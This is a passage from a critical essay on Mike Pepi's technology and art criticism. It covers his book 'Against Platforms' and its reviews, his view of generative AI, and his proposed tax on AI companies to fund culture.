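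His boldest claim is that the aesthetic impulse is "impervious to computational imitation", but Syms's chatbot doesn't support it. Pepi calls the program artificially intelligent, but he also says that two laptops display its logic tree, and The Shed describes responses that Syms had programmed. The wit is hers, so the chatbot shows little about what a machine could produce without her.

If Pepi meant that computers can't make convincing images, he was wrong, because image generators can now imitate almost any style. He may instead have meant that people will still want to connect with another person through art, however good the imitations become. That is still plausible and close to his 2022 argument in Frieze about human authorship. But it is a claim about audiences, and he would have done better to present it as one in 2019.

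### The charge of nostalgia

In *Contemporary Art’s Twin Follies*, published in Spike Art Magazine in September 2024, Pepi criticised the art institutions he had been defending. The article opens in the gardens of Schönbrunn palace in Vienna, where he went to see a "Roman Ruin" and slowly realised it was a fake. The Habsburgs had it built as a ruin in 1778, and visitors enjoyed its melancholy even though they always knew it was artificial.

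Much new art gives Pepi the same feeling. He sees artists rearranging the forms of past decades, curators adding texts that include the word "urgent", and a shrinking group of specialists approving. He says the Whitney Biennial regularly does this.

He compares the second, angrier kind of nostalgia to re-enacting American Civil War battles. In his view, curators keep refighting the institutional struggles of the 1960s, as if changing wall text could defeat colonialism. His example is the main exhibition of the 2024 Venice Biennale, "Foreigners Everywhere". He welcomes its subject but thinks it was more a conversation with earlier curators than a help to migrants. "The war inside the institutions is over", he writes. This repeats his 2018 argument about the wrong target, but with less hope that museums will find the right one.

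The essay is funny and probably right about the wall texts, but it has little evidence. Pepi discusses no individual work from either biennial and says that no artist or institution is guiltier than the rest, which makes the charge hard to test. The Civil War comparison is also unfair, because he calls the re-enactors almost certainly racist and then says that much of the art world is not very different, although he shares the curators' causes.

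Pepi is a little nostalgic himself. He writes that contemporary art has lost the influence it once had in political and formal debates. In his 2013 gallery review, he had teased artists for imagining this kind of better past.

A year later another critic, Jeppe Ugelvig, returned to the subject in Spike with more sympathy for nostalgia. In *Nothing New But What's Forgotten* (2025), he points out that "corporate algorithms" are drawing the public away from exhibitions to YouTube and TikTok, and that contemporary art can hardly compete with them. Pepi had made similar arguments for ten years, but his own essay on the subject mentions digital technology only once, in a list of issues that artists still care about.

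## 2024 to 2026: "Against Platforms", its reception and later work

Melville House, a Brooklyn publisher, released Pepi's book "Against Platforms" a few months after the Spike essay. The 224-page paperback went on sale on 7 January 2025, according to Penguin Random House (2025). Its copyright page lists 2025 as the year of first publication, but also a 2024 copyright and a first printing in October 2024. The publisher probably printed copies early to leave time for reviews and deliveries.

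Chapter 8, "Software Is Hard", adapts and extends "Asynchronous!", Pepi's 2016 essay on computer chips and Uber drivers.

### A book of replies

Pepi couldn't reduce the case against platforms to one principle, so he built the book around the myths that he thinks keep Silicon Valley in charge. The introduction lists fourteen replies to those myths, such as "Algorithms are made of people" and "Crowdsourcing is a race to the bottom". He told Tasteland that he had adapted the chapter titles from a list he made five or six years earlier. The replies are easy to remember, but several are too absolute to be true as written.

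One slogan is "Your brain is not a computer, and your computer is not a brain". Pepi adds that some things cannot be automated and that machines cannot have some kinds of intelligence. Neither claim follows from the slogan. A dishwasher washes plates without hands. To show that a machine can't do a job, Pepi would need to say something about the job itself, not only that brains and computers differ.

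His reply about data is stronger. Data is never "raw", he writes, because people always distort it somewhat when they capture and model it. Suppose a city plans its cycle lanes from journeys logged on a phone app. The map will show plenty of trips by people who ride for exercise, but none by a cleaner who cycles to work at five in the morning and has never heard of the app. Even though every line on the map is accurate, the planners could put the lanes in the wrong streets. Pepi made a similar point about museum records in 2014. Some data is still better than other data, and the city could measure the app's error by counting bicycles at a few junctions.

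Pepi also writes that nobody can solve a social problem with a technical solution, then softens this by saying that technical fixes "often" treat only the symptom. Only the softer claim is defensible, since London's sewers ended the city's cholera epidemics without ending poverty. A public body still had to build them.

The book's best illustration, which Pepi and his hosts discussed on Tasteland, compares two attempts to involve people in local government. Kitchen Democracy, a website in Berkeley, California, let residents comment on local questions without going to a meeting. It favoured people who had internet access and had heard of the site. Pepi calls it a "proto platform". The Cleveland Documenters programme sends people to public meetings and publishes their reports online. The Documenters use software only to distribute the reports, while Kitchen Democracy used it to replace part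 of the meeting.

The comparison is good, but the two projects met different needs. A nurse who works evenings can read a Documenters report the next morning, but the report doesn't give her a way to speak at the meeting, which Kitchen Democracy at least tried to do.

Pepi ends the book with "Platforms are not institutions", the contrast he had developed in "Heavy Machinery". The last chapter opens with Joshua Citarella, an artist and podcaster from Pepi's New York circle, at breaking point. Citarella had tried four to six platforms, by Pepi's count, looking for one that worked. Pepi thinks artists and journalists keep doing this because they want things from platforms that only institutions provide.

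A member of Citarella's online discussion group objected that some platforms, perhaps Reddit, do use software to keep a community stable. Pepi partly agreed, telling Tasteland that software can support a good community, but nearly every platform has investors who demand growth, so the community needs an institution underneath it. He also said these things exist on a spectrum. This argument is better than the slogan because it attributes the fault to ownership and money.

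### Humanism and techno-progressivism

"This is not an anti-tech jeremiad", Pepi writes in the introduction. He says he isn't against algorithms, or against tech workers, since he is one. He calls himself a humanist, by which he means someone who believes that some things have a meaning nobody can measure or share online, and that people should be the main judges of how they live.

Pepi calls his view of technology techno-progressivism. In this view, technology improves life in some areas, a little at a time, and people should judge each new use on its merits while suspecting that it may only benefit those who already have power. A techno-progressive on a school board, for example, might buy software that schedules buses but refuse software that grades essays.

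This moderate position is hard to reconcile with another reply, in which he said that what we call technology is "just capitalism, but faster and worse". If capitalism takes control of technical tools in nearly every case, as he goes on to say, there is little point in judging each one separately. Pepi seems to hold the moderate position. He wants to win over the people who build platforms, and he told Tasteland that critics make an "unforced error" when they focus on the technology and neglect the people who control it.

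Pepi directs his polemic at social arrangements rather than tools, but he also thinks that interfaces and rules encode certain behaviours, which is why he wants the public to scrutinise them. Kirkus Reviews, an American magazine of short book reviews, therefore oversimplifies his position when it summarises him as believing that technology is "just a tool". One of the Tasteland hosts explained the difference between a tool and a platform by saying that a platform, unlike a wrench, holds a good deal of information about its users and can use it.

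Pepi also fits the "tech left" less well than his publisher's description suggests. On Tasteland, he criticised people in that camp who hope to build a left-wing utopia with the same tools, and said that a techno-fix isn't good just because leftists propose it.

### Generative AI in the book

The introduction opens with Apple's 2024 advertisement for the iPad. A hydraulic press in a warehouse slowly crushes an arcade machine, tins of paint, a piano, guitars and a clay bust while a Sonny and Cher song plays. A voice then announces that the most powerful iPad is also the thinnest. Artists hated the advertisement, and Apple apologised and cancelled plans to air it on television.

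Apple presumably meant that all these tools now fit inside one thin tablet, and Pepi accepts this. But he thinks the advertisement upset people because AI companies were then promising to do nearly all the creative work that the crushed objects stood for. When he watched it again on YouTube, the next video on Apple's channel advertised the company's new AI features. His account is weak evidence of Apple's intentions, since an iPad isn't generative AI, but it fairly reflects the mood among artists in 2024.

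His more substantial argument is that companies could build generative AI only because people had spent decades uploading trillions of pieces of data without knowing what they would be for. This is partly why he warns against "open access" in another of his replies. On Tasteland he applied the warning to Aaron Swartz, the activist whom US prosecutors charged after he downloaded academic articles in bulk from the library JSTOR. Pepi thought Swartz had good political intentions, but said the campaign to make everything free had ended up supplying AI companies with training data. Pepi said he had received death threats for an earlier version of this opinion.

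This was brave for a critic on the left to say, but Pepi claims vindication too easily. AI companies also trained on pirated copies of books that were never free, so charging readers more wouldn't have kept the text from those companies. Pepi is more persuasive when he says that readers who expect free PDFs have made it harder for writers to earn a living.

Pepi doesn't think AI will simply end work. He told Tasteland that earlier machines replaced furniture makers, who then did something else, and he expects some of the same with AI. He worries instead that AI may discourage people from wanting to make furniture, or anything else.

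Pepi's central claim about machines is that humans should be the arbiters. This is a value judgement, so no advance in AI could refute it. For example, a hospital might have a program that diagnoses better than its doctors and still want a doctor to be accountable to the patient.

Pepi's claim that some things cannot be automated is an empirical one, but nobody can test it until he says which things he means. He was more specific on Tasteland in January 2025, when he complained that chatbots wait for instructions and never "go the extra mile". That was fair at the time, but by late 2026 companies were selling agents that worked alone for hours and started some tasks without being asked.

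Evidence from music streaming partly supports him. In 2026 the streaming service Deezer reported that it receives about 75,000 AI-generated tracks a day, 44% of all uploads, according to RightsTech's *Taxing the Slop*. Those tracks got less than 3% of streams, so the audience for AI-generated music doesn't yet match the supply. Part of the gap may be due to crowding, since most new human musicians get few listeners too.

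Pepi also predicts that platforms "will soon crush under the weight of their own contradictions". "Soon" looks wrong, though he is bound to be right eventually because nothing grows for ever. Google Cloud's revenue rose 82% to $24.8 billion in the second quarter of 2026, according to *Aftermarket Harnesses* by the venture investor Tunguz. Google Cloud is only one business, and it rents out computing power, but Pepi counts companies that own server infrastructure as platforms. Generative AI has so far given at least one of them a new way to grow.

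### The remedy and the reviews

Pepi wants new institutions that use digital technology for their own purposes. His most concrete proposal is StateBook, Citarella's idea for a "public option" for the web, a government alternative to the private platforms. According to Open Letters Review, everyone would receive an email address from the US Postal Service at birth. Pepi places StateBook in the tradition of the New Deal, the GI Bill, which paid for veterans' education, and the National Endowment for the Arts.

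The postal service is a sensible model in some ways. It has to serve every address, even unprofitable ones, and US law protects sealed letters from inspection without a warrant. Someone locked out by her private email provider can lose years of messages and have nobody to appeal to. A public provider would have to answer to courts and elected representatives.

The reviewer Steve Donoghue thinks Pepi doesn't notice "the horrors of what he's endorsing". Donoghue doesn't say what they are, but surveillance is the obvious one. The Snowden leaks, which Pepi welcomed, were about government surveillance. A state account that follows each citizen from birth would need very strong protection against the state, but StateBook as Donoghue describes it includes none.

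StateBook also shows why the definition of a platform matters. In February 2025, an anonymous reader who had wanted to like the book complained on the personal site Obsidian Rook that Pepi never explains the word, and asked whether he really wants better platforms. Pepi had admitted on Tasteland that the term escapes any simple definition and that people know a platform when they see one. That test is enough to identify Uber as a platform. But StateBook would connect users on terms set by its owner, so it would be both a platform and a public institution. Pepi can accept this if his real objection is to private ownership, but then the title "Against Platforms" would not describe his argument accurately.

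The Obsidian Rook reader also reasonably asked what people should add to technology if the utopians' mistake is to rely on it alone. Pepi's answer is institutions, but he says little about how to build them.

Only a few reviews of *Against Platforms* have turned up, and most of them complain that it says too little about what should be done. Kirkus liked the debunking but found that Pepi "has little to offer as far as what needs to be done". Donoghue admired his "corrosive clarity" about the industry but found much of the book padded and called his idea of a new institution necessarily vague. *Ideological Platforms*, another review, was published in the Netherlands in May 2025. The media theorist Douglas Rushkoff praised the book in a publicity endorsement.

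Donoghue is unfair on one point. He quotes Pepi's question "Why shouldn't we use our existing institutions?" and says that only a stupefyingly naive person could ask it sincerely. But in the introduction, Pepi asks it about companies that make money by helping people avoid institutions. He next asks how to reshape institutions that platforms are slowly destroying, so he clearly knows that they are in poor condition.

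Pepi's defence against the complaint about remedies is in the introduction, where he writes that good criticism "does not need to provide a blueprint". This is generally right, since an engineer who finds cracks in a bridge has done something useful even if she can't design a new one. But the complaint is fair to this book, because Pepi ends the same introduction by calling it "a map of how we might build" new institutions. On Tasteland he conceded that his side lacked examples and plans, and said that "profound exhaustion" with platforms made up for it. Exhaustion may persuade people to leave a platform, but it doesn't give them an alternative.

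### Interviews, courses and a newsletter

Pepi spent much of 2025 explaining the book on podcasts. Two days after publication, he appeared on Citarella's show, where they discussed their long collaboration (Metacast lists the episode as *Against Platforms w/ Mike Pepi* (2025)). In March he talked on Scratching the Surface about why Silicon Valley needs the art world more than the reverse. Jesse Damiani interviewed him for more than an hour and a half on Urgent Futures.

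He extended the argument to AI companies on Keen On America, Andrew Keen's interview show. He grouped OpenAI with Meta and Amazon as companies that insert themselves between people and their activities, collect data and keep control. Their leaders may disagree about politics, but Pepi thinks the need for growth makes them all "prisoners of the platform". His argument fits a chatbot that people use in place of a newspaper or a search engine better than it fits a model that a company pays to run on its own documents, with nobody else involved.

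That autumn he began teaching. Do Not Research's *DNR Fall 25* (2025) describes a technology criticism course, somewhere between a class and a reading group, that met on four Monday evenings in October and November. Students had to get about nine books and read the core parts of two or three for each meeting. They started with the philosophy of technology, went on to whether tools can be neutral and where digital utopianism came from, and finished with platform capitalism today. All 17 places sold. Pepi offered the course again in March 2026, according to Metalabel, the site that sells places on it.

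He also writes a Substack newsletter, Heavy Machinery, named after his 2018 series. It has occasional free posts and a paid subscription at $5 a month. The newsletters he recommends include one by Ben Davis, the critic who told him in Frieze that machines were plainly creative. Substack is itself a platform, so a strict reader of the book might object to his using it, while a techno-progressive would ask what it does for writers and what it takes from them.

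### The slop tax

Pepi used the newsletter to publish the plan that reviewers had found missing from the book. In *The Slop Tax, a Brief Introduction*, an undated draft, he calls it "a blueprint, if you will". "Slop" commonly means low-effort material that people generate with AI and post in bulk. On Tasteland, he had treated slop as a test of whether a service cares what its users upload.

He proposes that AI companies worth more than about $1 billion pay 0.5% to 1.2% of their market value each year, depending on their size. The money would go to a Cultural Trust Vehicle, a public body with an appointed board and open records, to fund artists, journalists, researchers and cultural organisations. Recipients would keep their copyright and could keep their work out of training data. His precedent is the Works Progress Administration, the New Deal agency that employed artists and writers in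 the 1930s.

Pepi estimates that the tax would raise $200 billion a year. The National Endowment for the Arts has an annual budget of about $210 million, so the trust's would be almost a thousand times as large. It could pay four million people $50,000 each. But a 1% tax raises $200 billion only if the companies are together worth $20 trillion, so the tax would have to cover the full value of the biggest technology companies, including the parts that sell phones or deliver parcels.

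The tax would also be heavier than 1% sounds. An AI company that investors value at $50 billion, with $2 billion in revenue and no profit, would owe $500 million every year, a quarter of its revenue.

In spring 2026 Pepi brought a version of the idea to a wider public, with an op-ed in the Guardian in April and an essay in *Internet Sovereignty*, a collection that Elle Griffin organised for the online magazine The Elysian. Griffin (2026) had announced in *Writing Prompt* in January that he would write about the internet as a public good, so he seems to have changed subject. The Elysian's *The case for taxing AI slop* opens with imagined beneficiaries, including a writer whose copy-editing income has disappeared and who can finish a book only because his publisher gets money to pay for his mother's carer.

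RightsTech reports that critics of such taxes ask who would decide what counts as slop. The question matters less for Pepi's levy, because it would be based on a company's value rather than its output. But someone would still have to define slop so that the trust could avoid funding people who make it and officials could decide which platforms have done enough to ban it.

The larger problem is that a company would owe the same amount whether its model produced a million fake songs or none. A reader of The Elysian pointed out that this makes it a general tax on big AI companies rather than a tax on slop. A reply, probably Pepi's own, said that anyone who replaces creative or cognitive work with AI is to some extent producing slop. That definition is far too broad, since it covers a doctor who uses AI to summarise her notes. It also conflicts with techno-progressivism, which is supposed to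 judge each use separately. Pepi would do better to admit that the tax is compensation for people whose work AI companies used, which is a respectable aim.

RightsTech prefers a tax on the volume of output, which would at least make mass production more expensive. Representative Greg Casar of Texas has proposed a similar tax in Congress, on tokens, the small units of text that AI models process (TaxProf Blog's *NY Times* reproduces part of an interview about it). A volume tax would discourage slop better than Pepi's tax, but it would also tax the doctor's summary.

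One reader of Pepi's draft loved the idea but worried that it would leave AI companies in charge as long as they paid enough to culture. The funding makes this worry more serious. If AI share prices halved, the trust's tax income would eventually halve too, and Pepi's plan to average valuations over several quarters would only delay the cut. He wants the trust to build up its own investments over time, but until it did, artists would depend on the continued success of the companies whose product he calls slop.
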